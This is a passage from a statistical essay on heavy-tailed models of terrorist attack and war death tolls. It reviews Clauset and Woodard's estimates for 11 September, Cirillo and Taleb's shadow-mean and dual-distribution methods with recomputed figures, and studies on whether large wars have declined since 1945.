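| GPD | 10 | 9% | 3–18% |
| GPD | 50 | 1% | 0–7% |
| GPD | 100 | 0% | 0–0.2% |

Clauset and Woodard conclude from the first four rows that 11 September was not an outlier, since every estimate is well above 1 percent. They present the models separately because averaging them could hide the uncertainty about the tail and make the interval look too precise. At a threshold of 10, the GPD's estimate is close to the lognormal's. But when the GPD is fitted only to the 33 attacks that killed more than 100 people, the tail is so light that an attack as large as 11 September becomes practically impossible, which would make it an outlier. The comment reasonably questions whether the 853 attacks with more than 10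 deaths are comparable to 11 September. However, 33 attacks are few for estimating ξ, and an interval as narrow as 0 to 0.2 percent does not deserve much confidence either.

Clauset and Woodard's own checks show similar sensitivity. For attacks in developed countries, the chance was 3 percent when the algorithm set the threshold and 23 percent when they fixed it at 10 deaths. In the Global Terrorism Database, a larger collection with a broader definition of terrorism, the algorithm set the threshold at 39 deaths and the estimate rose to 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent.

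Mohler traced part of the problem to the threshold rule. Bombings had the highest estimate of any weapon type, 37 percent, but the power law visibly failed to fit the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings. When he allowed the exponent to change at 80 deaths, the estimate fell to about 4 percent. He chose the break by eye, and a likelihood-ratio test favoured the two-part curve only at p = 0.07, so his figure is not obviously better. He also asked whether some kinds of attack could be as deadly as the power law implies. With a = 1.4, about one record in a hundred would include an attack with more than 37,000 deaths, which is hard to imagine with knives or guns.

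Another comment proposed the tapered Pareto, a power law multiplied by an exponential decay, as an alternative. It usually falls faster than a stretched exponential, and under it 11 September might be an outlier after all.

Several commentators doubted that four decades of attacks come from one unchanging distribution. Gill suggested that the two clusters of thresholds, around 10 and around 5, might reflect different eras of terrorism. Clauset and Woodard attribute them to a slight bend in the data that may come from mixing different types of attack. They accept that the process is unlikely to be stationary over the long term, but found a similar risk when they used only data from before the 2001 attacks.

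### The forecast for 2012–2021

For the forecast, Clauset and Woodard put 11 September back into the data and assumed that 8.3 percent of deadly attacks would kill at least 10 people, as in the previous decade. The number of attacks was much harder to predict. It had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They therefore calculated the chance of another attack with at least 2,749 deaths under three assumptions about the number of future attacks.

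| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ("optimistic") | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 94% | 82% | 64% |

Mohler modelled the frequency of attacks as fluctuating but tending to return to its average. He expected 1,000 to 3,000 attacks with 10 or more deaths over the decade, which fits the middle row, where 8.3 percent of 20,000 attacks is about 1,650. White was more sceptical of forecasts based on past counts. Nobody had assassinated an American president by 1864, so such a forecast for the next forty years would have been zero, but three presidents were assassinated in that time. A similar forecast in 1902 would have been five for the twentieth century, but there was one.

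No single attack between 2012 and 2021 killed 2,749 or more people. The deadliest was probably Islamic State's massacre of between 1,100 and 1,700 captured Iraqi recruits at Camp Speicher in June 2014. Two months later the same group attacked the Yazidis around Sinjar, and estimates of the death toll reach about 3,000. Those deaths occurred over many days and in many places, so most databases would list them as separate events. A database that combined them into one attack would contain an event on the scale that Clauset and Woodard considered.

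If we accept that no such attack took place, the outcome is compatible with every model in the middle row. The power law gave a quiet decade a 54 percent chance and the lognormal 81 percent. Someone who thought the two equally likely in 2011 should now favour the lognormal by only 60 to 40. At the same rate of attacks, the odds would reach 20 to 1 only after more than seven quiet decades.

The evidence for the lognormal is stronger if attacks were more frequent. In the bottom row, a quiet decade had only a 6 percent chance under the power law and a 36 percent chance under the lognormal, which would move even odds to about 86 to 14 in favor of the lognormal. Attacks increased worldwide until 2014 and then fell, but the RAND series stopped in 2009, so there is no count using the same definition to measure how far the decade's attack frequency was above the middle row's.

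## Infinite averages and the ceiling set by world population

The curve that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to two thousand years of armed conflict has an infinite mean, unlike the power law for terrorist attacks. It also gives a small probability to a war that kills more people than are alive. They corrected for this by capping deaths in the model at the world's population.

An infinite mean undermines many standard tools of risk management. For example, regulators use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, to set the capital a firm must hold. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that expected shortfall can be infinite when losses have an infinite mean, which makes it hard to interpret as a reserve. The expected death toll of the next war is hard to interpret for the same reason.

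### A list of 565 conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb's list contains 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians. It runs from Boudica's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State, which was still under way in 2015. Their sources include Phillips and Axelrod's *Encyclopedia of Wars* and Necrometrics, a website that compiles published death tolls. They included the killings under Stalin and Mao because earlier studies of war deaths had done so. Some tolls include deaths from famine, as at the siege of Jerusalem, while others count only soldiers killed directly.

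*The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, a 2016 paper for a Nobel symposium, retells the study for non-statisticians. Half of the conflicts killed no more than 40,000 people each, and three quarters killed no more than 182,000, but the average is 1.07 million. World War II accounts for about 12 percent of the deaths on the list.

Historians often disagree about a war's death toll, so the list gives low, middle and high estimates where they exist. To compare wars from different centuries, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled each toll to the population of 2015, which they put at 7.2 billion. The table shows four of the conflicts, in millions of people.

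| Conflict | Low | Middle | High | World population at the time | Middle estimate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 202 | 1,352 |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 8 | 13 | 36 | 240 | 389 |
| World War I | 14.7 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 1,777 | 63 |
| World War II | 48 | 73 | 85 | 2,307 | 228 |

Rescaling moves World War II from first to third among these four. It also magnifies disagreements about ancient wars. The high estimate for the An Lushan rebellion is based on a fall in the Chinese tax census, which may be partly because fewer officials were left to do the counting. After rescaling, estimates for the rebellion range from 240 million to almost 1.1 billion.

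It is also unclear what counts as one war. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined, treats the Mongol invasions as a single event lasting more than 125 years. Historians divide the same invasions into between 12 and 55 conflicts. In the symposium paper, Cirillo and Taleb divide long conflicts into units of at most 25 years, about one generation. In their original paper, they concede that any such limit is arbitrary and ask why it should not be 17 years. They do not seem to have applied the rule throughout, since the published excerpt of the list counts the Three Kingdoms as one sixty-year event.

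### The fitted tail and the impossible war

For the raw tolls, Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which 331 of the conflicts exceed. They estimated ξ = 1.4985, with a standard error of 0.12, and σ = 90,620. The chance that a war above the threshold kills more than x people is then

P(X > x, given X > 25,000) = (1 + 1.4985 × (x − 25,000)/90,620)^(−1/1.4985)

For 73 million deaths, the middle estimate for World War II, the bracket is about 1,208 and the chance is 0.88 percent. For 7.2 billion deaths, the bracket is about 119,000 and the chance is 0.041 percent, or 1 in 2,400, although it should be zero.

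Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that most applications of extreme value theory fit only the top 5 percent or less of a record, but they fit 59 percent of their list, or 331 wars. More than half of those wars killed fewer than 182,000 people each. The estimate of ξ therefore depends heavily on wars with tolls about 40,000 times smaller than the world's population.

The fit also predicts slightly too many enormous wars. It predicts that 2.9 of the 331 wars would have more than 73 million deaths, but none on the list do. *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications* (2008) describes a simple test that calculates how often a true power law would produce a largest event as small as the one observed. The same reasoning gives a 5.5 percent chance for the fitted GPD, which is weak evidence that the raw tail bends downwards before it reaches the size of World War II. Cirillo and Taleb also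 noticed a bend in their plot and attributed it to the small number of very large wars. The rescaled tolls show less sign of a bend. The fit predicts about 1.7 wars larger than the Three Kingdoms, and there is an 18 percent chance of a list with none.

In a stationary process, anything with a positive probability in each war will eventually happen, even if the average toll is finite. Cirillo and Taleb write that if the mean were truly infinite, the annihilation of humanity would be just a matter of time, but their corrected model also gives human extinction a positive probability.

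### The logarithm that removes the ceiling

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, found a way to keep the GPD while respecting the ceiling. Let L be the threshold, H the ceiling and y the toll of a war. They replace y with

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

and fit the GPD to z. They call the distribution of z the dual distribution. When y = L, z is also L. As y approaches H, the number of survivors, H − y, approaches zero, and z grows without limit. The GPD can thus continue forever in z while y never passes H.

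| Share of 7.2 billion people killed | Toll (y) | Dual value (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72 million |
| 19% | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 90% | 6.5 billion | 16.6 billion |
| 99% | 7.1 billion | 33.2 billion |

No conflict on the list killed more than 19 percent of the people alive at the time, so the transformation hardly changes the data. For rescaled tolls above 145,000, Cirillo and Taleb estimate ξ = 1.5868 and σ = 497,436 before the transformation, and ξ = 1.5915 and σ = 496,668 after it. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the fit to the transformed data (p = 0.37).

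The far tail changes more. To find the chance that a war above 145,000 deaths kills at least 90 percent of humanity, put the dual value of 16.6 billion into the GPD:

(1 + 1.5915 × 16.6 billion/496,668)^(−1/1.5915) = 0.11 percent

Using the actual toll of 6.5 billion instead gives 0.19 percent. The ceiling therefore lowers the estimate from about 1 in 520 to 1 in 930.

Because z depends on the logarithm of the number of survivors, each tenfold reduction in survivors adds the same 16.6 billion to z. Going from 90 percent killed to 99 percent therefore doubles z. Under this power law, about 65 percent of events that reach one size also reach twice that size, so the model implies that about 65 percent of the wars that kill 90 percent of humanity also kill 99 percent. Nearly a quarter of the wars that kill 90 percent leave fewer than one survivor, which makes the chance of extinction about 1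 in 3,900 for each war above the threshold. These proportions follow from the choice of a logarithm, and the record contains no remotely comparable war to check them against.

### Recomputing the shadow mean

Taleb and Cirillo call the average toll under the ceiling the shadow mean, because it is not directly visible in the data. Writing a for 1/ξ and k for σ/H, the formula is

E[Y] = L + (H − L) × e^(ak) × (ak)^a × Γ(1 − a, ak)

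Here Γ(s, x) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(s − 1)e^(−t) from x to infinity. For the dual data, a is 0.628 and ak is 0.0000433. The three factors after (H − L) are about 1.00004, 0.00181 and 2.33, which gives a shadow mean of 30.5 million deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb report 36.9 million for the same threshold. Setting a to 0.6 and σ to 497,436, the scale for the rescaled data, gives exactly that figure and also reproduces the 40.4 million they report for a ceiling of 9 billion. They most likely rounded the tail exponent a from 0.63 to 0.6 before using it. The rounding changes the result so much because the formula raises a very small number to the power a.

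Recorded wars above 145,000 deaths have a sample mean of 17.7 million deaths, so the correction reduces the ratio of shadow mean to sample mean from 2.08 to 1.72. The claim that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the sample mean still holds at this threshold.

The result changes more at a threshold of 50,000, where adjusting the scale and using the unrounded exponent lowers the shadow mean from the 36.8 million printed by Cirillo and Taleb to about 24 million. That is 1.9 times the sample mean of 12.8 million, whereas they conclude that the sample mean is too low by a factor of nearly three. Their shadow mean is almost the same as at 145,000, but lowering the threshold adds smaller wars, which must pull the average down, as it does in the sample. The printed figure again comes from a = 0.6 and σ = 497,436, although the scale of a GPD should shrink when the threshold does.

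The symposium paper has errors of its own. It gives 28 million as the average toll of recorded wars with more than 50 million victims, which is impossible. The intended threshold was probably 500,000, for which the original paper gives a sample mean of 28.8 million.

For the raw tolls, the formula gives a shadow mean of about 7.7 million for wars with more than 25,000 deaths. The recorded wars above that threshold average only 1.8 million. The gap is wider than for the rescaled tolls because no war in the raw data killed more than about 1 percent of 7.2 billion people, while the fitted curve extends to the full 7.2 billion.

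Much of the shadow mean comes from wars that have never happened. A war larger than the Three Kingdoms in rescaled deaths has a chance of about 1 in 200, and such wars contribute 63 percent of the 30.5 million, including 44 percent from wars that kill more than half of humanity. The size of Cirillo and Taleb's correction therefore depends on the shape of the curve between the Three Kingdoms and the ceiling, where no observations can test it.

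### Truncated and tapered tails

Insurers face the same problem with policies that cap the amount they can lose, and statisticians have proposed other ways to stop a power law. The simplest is truncation, which removes everything above a point T and spreads the lost probability over the rest. If S(y) is the exceedance probability without a ceiling, the truncated one is

(S(y) − S(T))/(1 − S(T))

As y approaches T, this falls to zero. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that a tail truncated at a fixed point has a true shape parameter of −1. Analysts often cannot tell whether a tail is truncated. *Extreme value statistics for truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues, 2014) develops estimates of the exponent and of extreme sizes that work in both cases, along with a plot that helps to distinguish them. *Tail fitting for truncated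 and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes, 2015) adds a formal test for truncation.

A tapered power law multiplies S(y) by e^(−(y − u)/θ), which gradually bends the curve downwards, with θ setting the size at which the bend becomes noticeable. Its mean is finite whatever the value of ξ, but it has no ceiling. With θ equal to the world's population, the war fit still gives a 0.07 percent chance of a toll above that population.

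Taleb and Cirillo describe another option, which leaves the power law unchanged up to H and assigns all the remaining probability to H. For wars, any modeled death toll above the world's population would count as the death of everyone.

The table applies each method to wars above 145,000 deaths. All rows use ξ = 1.5915 and σ = 496,668, though refitting each model would change these values somewhat.

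| Treatment of the tail | Kills over 10% | Kills over 50% | Kills over 90% | Mean toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 0.77% | 0.28% | 0.19% | infinite |
| Remaining probability piled on 7.2 billion | 0.77% | 0.28% | 0.19% | 34.4 million |
| Dual distribution | 0.75% | 0.23% | 0.11% | 30.5 million |
| Tapered, θ = 7.2 billion | 0.70% | 0.17% | 0.08% | 30.5 million |
| Truncated at 7.2 billion | 0.59% | 0.10% | 0.012% | 21.4 million |
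| Tapered, θ = 1.44 billion | 0.47% | 0.023% | 0.002% | 16.5 million |

The dual distribution and the distribution tapered at 7.2 billion have practically the same mean because the integrals that give their means are nearly identical. Their tails still differ, so an estimate for the largest wars can be wrong even when the average toll is plausible.

Taleb and Cirillo object that truncation creates a "cliff", a sudden drop in the density at the ceiling, which makes risk measures unstable. Their dual distribution avoids the cliff, but its density rises without limit just below the ceiling, which seems no more realistic. They also argue that truncation gives a higher mean than their method, particularly when a is below 1. With the war parameters, however, truncation gives a lower mean, 21.4 million against 30.5 million. Re-estimating ξ for the truncated model could narrow or reverse this gap.

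They set tapering aside because it does not allow the immediate use of extreme value theory. This reason is one of convenience and does not make a tapered tail less likely to be true. The last row places the bend at a fifth of the world's population, close to the share that died in the Three Kingdoms. Its mean of 16.5 million is nearer to the sample mean than the dual distribution's is, and its probability of a war that kills 90 percent of humanity is about 50 times lower. Because no war on record killed more than 19 percent, the record cannot show which of the two is closer to the truth. Knowing the exact ceiling therefore does little to determine the probability of a war that comes near it.

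### Checks on the data

Cirillo and Taleb tested how much their estimate of ξ depends on particular wars. In a jackknife test, they randomly removed up to 10 percent of the wars with more than 25,000 deaths, refitted the tail, and repeated this 100,000 times. The estimate stayed above 1 in more than 99 percent of the samples, and fell below 1 only when most of the removed wars were among the largest, such as the two world wars. In a separate test with 100,000 bootstrap samples, ξ was 1 or less in under 0.5 percent of them.

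To allow for unreliable tolls, they generated 100,000 alternative histories, each giving every war a random toll between its low and high estimates. The plotted values of the tail exponent, a, run from about 0.56 to 0.68. All of them imply an infinite mean if there is no ceiling, so that conclusion is robust. The shadow mean is much less robust. With the scale held fixed, it falls from about 48 million at a = 0.56 to about 22 million at a = 0.68.

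Removing conflicts at random is a poor imitation of how wars go missing from the record. Only 61 of the 565 conflicts date from before 1500, and the list has none from the Americas or Australia before Europeans arrived. Cirillo and Taleb argue that historians would not have overlooked a war with a million deaths, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa. If so, the missing wars are mostly small, and their absence makes the recorded tail look heavier than the real one. When Cirillo and Taleb used only conflicts since 1500, ξ fell from 1.50 to 1.41 for the raw tolls and from 1.59 to 1.47 for the rescaled ones, still well above 1 in both cases.

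Including only wars with more than 3,000 deaths causes a similar gap after rescaling. A war that killed 3,000 people in AD 60 has a rescaled toll of about 111,000, so a threshold of 145,000 is high enough to avoid the problem. At 50,000, which they also considered satisfactory, the tail should include ancient wars with as few as 1,400 deaths, but the data exclude wars that small.

Outsiders could not repeat the analysis with the original data. The economist Michael Spagat complained in a 2017 talk that Cirillo and Taleb refused to share their list. In *Pinker versus Taleb*, Spagat (2017) accepted that their methods appeared fairly robust to inaccurate tolls, but said others still needed to see the list to have confidence in the findings.

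*Statistics of War Casualties* (Mokhov, 2019), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Cirillo, compiled a new dataset of wars from 768 to 2019 and estimated ξ = 1.3 and σ = 193,397 above a threshold of 70,000 deaths. The resulting tail has an infinite mean, like Cirillo and Taleb's raw fit, but is thinner. Without a ceiling, a war above 70,000 deaths has a 0.025 percent chance of exceeding 7.2 billion deaths under Mokhov's fit. The corresponding figure from Cirillo and Taleb's is 0.06 percent.

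### Disputes over rescaling and a single process

Rescaling past death tolls to the modern population is justified in this model because a fixed ceiling of 7.2 billion makes sense only if tolls are shares of humanity. No war in 755 could have killed more than the 240 million people then alive. But rescaling also assumes that a war would have grown in proportion to the world's population. It turns the roughly 75,000 deaths in Boudica's revolt into 2.8 million, although most of humanity lived far beyond the revolt's reach. Cirillo and Taleb themselves observe that a war in ancient Italy could not affect people in Australia, while a modern one could spread everywhere.

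Rescaling the tolls has a large effect on the estimates for rare wars. Using the dual distribution, Cirillo and Taleb calculate that one conflict in 1,000 on their list would exceed a toll of 801 million with raw tolls and 4.75 billion with rescaled ones.

They had doubts about rescaling from the start. They quote the psychologist Robert Epstein, who objected in a review of Pinker's book that by such logic a larger world population would make more war deaths acceptable. They kept the rescaled figures for comparison with Pinker, who had used them, and answered the objection by showing that ξ exceeds 1 with or without rescaling. Spagat disagreed with Epstein, calling rescaling appropriate and consistent with Pinker's approach in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015).

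In that article, he objected mainly to the assumption that one stable process generated every large war for two thousand years, from Roman tortoise formations to nuclear attacks. Cirillo and Taleb deny making this assumption, and write that conflicts in different centuries and continents probably have different origins. They nevertheless treat all 331 wars as draws from one distribution when fitting their model. A mixture of different kinds of war can still have a GPD tail, but that tail describes the next war only if future wars come from the same mixture. Both their estimate of the shadow mean and their claim that the data show no downward trend in war depend on how much we can infer about wars since 1945 from earlier ones.

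## Whether large wars have become less likely

Richardson faced the same problem with a shorter record. According to Clauset, it covered only wars between states from 1820 to 1945. Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and their outbreaks follow a Poisson process. If he was right, and the exponent and the rate stay constant, a long quiet period can be due to chance alone, because very large wars come at irregular and sometimes very long intervals.

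Richardson was unsure whether there was a trend. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) quotes his conclusion that the variations in the record might be merely random. But *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) quotes another passage, in which he saw "a suggestion, but not a conclusive proof, that mankind has become less warlike". The number of wars had fallen slightly since 1829, although his theoretical model predicted it would rise with the world's population.

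No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in 1986, and Pinker cited it as evidence that violence has declined. Pinker knew that war deaths have a heavy tail, and wrote that a war with 100 million deaths was extremely but not astronomically unlikely. Cirillo and Taleb still rejected his conclusion, and the two sides debated it in the statistics magazine *Significance*, where Spagat joined Pinker.

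Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, quote Cirillo and Taleb's view that "there is no scientific basis for narratives about change in risk". This view is plausible because chance alone could explain why no war after 1945 has been as large as the First World War. The political scientist Kristian Gleditsch lists 362 wars that began between 1816 and 1945, two of them at least that large. If each of the 212 wars after 1945 had the same 2 in 362 chance of being that large, there would be a 31 percent chance that none was. After another 212 wars without one, the figure would be 10 percent.

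But Cirillo and Taleb fitted all 565 of their conflicts at once, so they could easily have missed a change late in the list. Spagat and van Weezel compare this to a coin that is fair for 500 flips and then lands heads only 30 percent of the time for the last 65. It would give about 270 heads in total, too close to the 283 expected from a fair coin to raise suspicion. The last 65 flips alone would give 19 or 20 heads instead of 32 or 33, and a fair coin gives so few only about once in 1,000 tries. To look for a change after 1945, we need to separate the later wars from the earlier ones.

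### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset made that comparison in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using the public Correlates of War dataset, which lists 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. Each killed at least 1,000 soldiers, and the death counts exclude civilians. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with α = 1.53 ± 0.07, which passes a goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.78). The gaps between outbreaks also fit a Poisson process, though less closely (p = 0.13).

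He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. The first row of the table follows from his counts for the other periods.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To see whether an unchanging process could produce this pattern, Clauset simulated alternative histories. He kept the real starting years of the 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random, with replacement, from the recorded sizes. In 62 percent of these histories, at least 64 years passed with no more than five large wars. In 11 percent, ten or more large wars began within 27 years, as they did around the two world wars. He concluded that neither the long peace nor the violence before it is unusual enough to show that the process changed.

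The 62 percent is the chance of such a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance that five or fewer would begin in the last 64, the years after 1939, is only about 10 percent. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons or the United Nations gave us a reason to expect fewer wars after 1945 can reasonably prefer the 10 percent figure. However, people noticed the quiet period after it happened, and they would have noticed one in another century too, which is a reason to prefer Clauset's 62 percent.

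His counts also show that the answer depends heavily on which earlier years we compare the long peace with. Large wars began about half as often after 1939 as in all the years before, but only slightly less often than in the years before 1914.

Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance per century of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which caused 16.6 million battle deaths. This figure appears to come from resampling the record rather than from the fitted power law. About 52 wars begin in a century, and if each has a 1 in 95 chance of matching the largest on record, the chance of at least one is 43 percent. The fitted power law gives 37 percent, or between 23 and 55 percent if its exponent α is one standard error higher or lower. Clauset reports an error of only ±1 percentage point, which seems to cover just the random variation between simulations. The resampled estimate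 depends on a single war, and a count of one is compatible with a chance of anywhere from about 1 to 95 percent per century.

He then asked how many more years the long peace would have to last to become statistically significant. He extended the simulations past 2003 at the old rate of new wars, and assumed that real large wars would continue to begin every 12.8 years. After about 100 more years, 95 percent of the simulated histories had accumulated more large wars than the real one. The 2018 paper gives a range of 100 to 140 years. Even if no large wars began after 2003, the peace would become significant only a few decades sooner. Since he compares running totals, the many large wars of 1914–1939 probably lengthen the wait by offsetting the quiet decades after them.

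Spagat and van Weezel object that if the data would be very hard to reconcile with an unchanging process after 100 peaceful years, they should already be somewhat hard to reconcile with one after 50. They also point out that other hypotheses pass Clauset's test. One is that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945. No war since then has come close to that size, so the data are also consistent with this hypothesis, although it implies a far safer world than an unchanging process does.

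### A war with a billion battle deaths

Clauset's estimates also give a probability for a war about 60 times deadlier than the Second World War. With his tail exponent of 0.53, the chance that a war above the threshold reaches a billion battle deaths is

(1,000,000,000/7,061)^(−0.53) = 0.0019

Only 51 of the 95 wars were above the threshold, which lowers the chance for any one war to about 0.0010. At 52.4 wars per century, the expected number is 0.052 per century, so the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−0.052), or about 5 percent.

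Clauset published a median wait of 1,339 years for such a war, according to Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, a 2018 interview with him. At a constant rate, this also means a 5 percent chance per century. The point estimates above give almost the same median, about 1,325 years.

Nautilus also reports a 5 percent chance that the war comes within 400 years and a 95 percent chance that it comes within 11,000. This range probably shows how much the estimated wait varies when Clauset refits the tail to resampled data. The lower figure is too high to describe the wait itself under a constant rate, because a median of 1,339 years implies a 5 percent chance within the first 99 years. Changing α by one standard error moves the chance per century to about 2 or 11 percent.

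The 5 percent estimate assumes that the rate and size distribution of wars stay constant over time, and that the power law continues to a billion deaths. The second assumption is especially hard to accept. A billion battle deaths would be about one in eight people alive today, and all of them would have to be soldiers, because the dataset leaves out civilians. That is roughly ten times as many people as served in all the armies of the Second World War. A nuclear war could kill a billion people, but far fewer of them would count as battle deaths.

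Clauset warned against treating the figure as a prediction and called its plausibility unknowable. He used it to argue that the process that produces wars must have changed at some point in the distant past, since an unchanging process would probably have produced such a war already. This argument is weak, because no war could have killed a billion people before about 1800, when the world's population first reached a billion.

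### Studies that find a change

Spagat and van Weezel made three defensible changes to Clauset's analysis. First, they divided battle deaths by the world's population, which moved the evidence towards a decline, but not far enough to be significant. Second, they moved the break from 1945 to 1950, which strengthened the evidence further. Third, they included civil wars. They needed all three changes to reject the hypothesis of no change, which they could then do with both Gleditsch's list of 574 wars and the Correlates of War. They accept that Clauset could be right about absolute deaths while they are right about deaths per person.

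Other researchers have estimated the date of a shift from the data. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the sizes of all 95 interstate wars instead of only the tail, and found that 1950 was the most likely date for a shift towards less deadly wars. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort, described in the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, had found 1965. Both analyses used essentially the same wars, so the fifteen-year gap suggests that the record does not fix the date at all precisely.

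Fagan and colleagues allowed any number of change points and made no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Their algorithm divides the record into segments with different distributions, with a penalty for each change point to keep it from adding too many. They tested several penalties on artificial power-law data, found that no single one was reliable, and placed most trust in the change points that appeared with two penalties.

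When they included civil and colonial wars from the Correlates of War data, they found changes just before the First World War and just after the Second. This supports the idea that something changed after 1945, but they describe it as an argument for an exceptionally violent period between two calmer ones. Dividing by world population added possible changes in 1883 and 1994. In Gleditsch's list, 1994 was the clearest date for deaths per person, while absolute deaths gave no date on which both penalties agreed. Conflicts between non-state groups showed no change, which is some reassurance that the method does not find breaks everywhere. Applying Cirillo and Taleb's adjustment for the ceiling on war deaths made little difference.

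Spagat and colleagues report that van Weezel, using a Bayesian approach, estimated a probability of at least 66 percent that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947. This is modest support for a decline.

All of these studies used the Correlates of War or lists derived from it, and Spagat and colleagues argue that these data are badly flawed. Before 1920, the interstate list in effect counts a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The list therefore contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884, long after the Opium Wars. It also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. Although it nominally begins in 1816, its first war is from 1823, so it misses the Napoleonic Wars and several others. Most of these gaps make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was, which makes a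 later decline harder to detect.

They instead used Project Mars, a dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall that covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. In these wars, military organisations fought each other directly and at least 500 people died on the battlefield. The fighters need not belong to recognised states. The choice of data reverses the comparison between centuries. Interstate wars in the Correlates of War began half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, whereas wars in Project Mars began almost twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950.

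The political scientist Bear Braumoeller concluded instead in *Only the Dead* (2019) that war had not become less deadly. Like Clauset, he fitted one power law to the wars up to the end of the Second World War and another to the wars since, and could not reject the hypothesis that both have the same exponent. His fit gives each war about a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as deadly as the Second World War, close to the roughly 1 in 165 chance given by Clauset's exponent. Spagat and van Weezel also found nearly identical exponents when they used absolute deaths, with α = 1.54 before the end of 1945 and 1.55 after it.

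| Study | Wars | Measure | Break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 interstate, 1823–2003 | battle deaths | 1940 | no significant change |
| Braumoeller | interstate, from 1816 | battle deaths | 1945 | same exponent before and after |
| Spagat and van Weezel | 574 interstate and civil, 1816–2007 | battle deaths per person | 1950 | significant decline |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 interstate, 1816–2007 | battle deaths | 1950, from the data | probable decline |
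| Fagan and colleagues | interstate, civil and others, 1816–2007 | both | about 1913, 1946 and 1994, from the data | several changes |
| Van Weezel | 1816–2007 | risk of death in battle | 1947 | at least a 66% chance of decline |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional, 1800–2011 | both | 1950 | fewer wars, but no clear change among the largest |

### Fewer wars, or smaller ones

Clauset and Braumoeller mainly tested whether large wars make up the same share of all wars as before. Spagat and colleagues asked how often wars above each size begin, which depends on both the number of wars and their sizes. They used the rate for 1800–1950 to calculate how many wars to expect in 1951–2011. The table applies their calculation to three sizes, using the low estimates of soldiers killed. The third row extends it to wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed, which they counted but did not test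 separately.

| Soldiers killed | Wars begun 1800–1950 | Predicted for 1951–2011 | Actual | Chance of so few if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 203 | 82 | 49 | below 0.01% |
| Over 4,178 (the median) | 98 | 40 | 28 | 3% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 62% |

The evidence that wars have become rarer is very strong for wars of all sizes counted together and fairly strong for the larger half. But the number of wars since 1950 that killed more than 100,000 soldiers is exactly what we would expect from the earlier rate. Such wars rose from 5 percent of all conventional wars to 8 percent, though only four occurred after 1950, so the rise may easily be chance. The apparent decline is therefore mostly in small and medium-sized wars, and it is little evidence about the risk of a very large one.

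These data do not show that the risk of very large wars stayed the same either. With four such wars predicted, a decline would be significant at the 2.5 percent level that Spagat and colleagues use only if none had occurred by 2011. If the true rate had halved in 1950, the test would have had only a 13 percent chance of detecting it. By their own calculations, they would also have less than an even chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in wars above the median size.

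A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability of a decline instead of only rejecting or not rejecting the hypothesis of no change, but it cannot add information that the record lacks. Spagat and colleagues began with a prior centred on the rate before 1950 and updated it with the wars since. For wars of all sizes, they found a 99 percent probability that the rate is now lower than the old one. With a prior based only on 1900–1950, when wars were less frequent but often larger, the probability is 94 percent. For wars with more than about 30,000 soldiers killed, the results are ambiguous, and some versions lean slightly against a decline.

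### Deaths or deaths per person

A constant number of war deaths can become a steep decline when divided by a growing population. The world had about one billion people in the 1820s and over six billion in 2003, so a war with 100,000 battle deaths would have killed about 10 in every 100,000 people in the 1820s but fewer than 2 in 2003. In the Project Mars dataset, the evidence for fewer wars after 1950 is much stronger when battle deaths are measured relative to world population. It remains significant even when the analysis includes only wars with at least 200,000 battle deaths, scaled to today's population.

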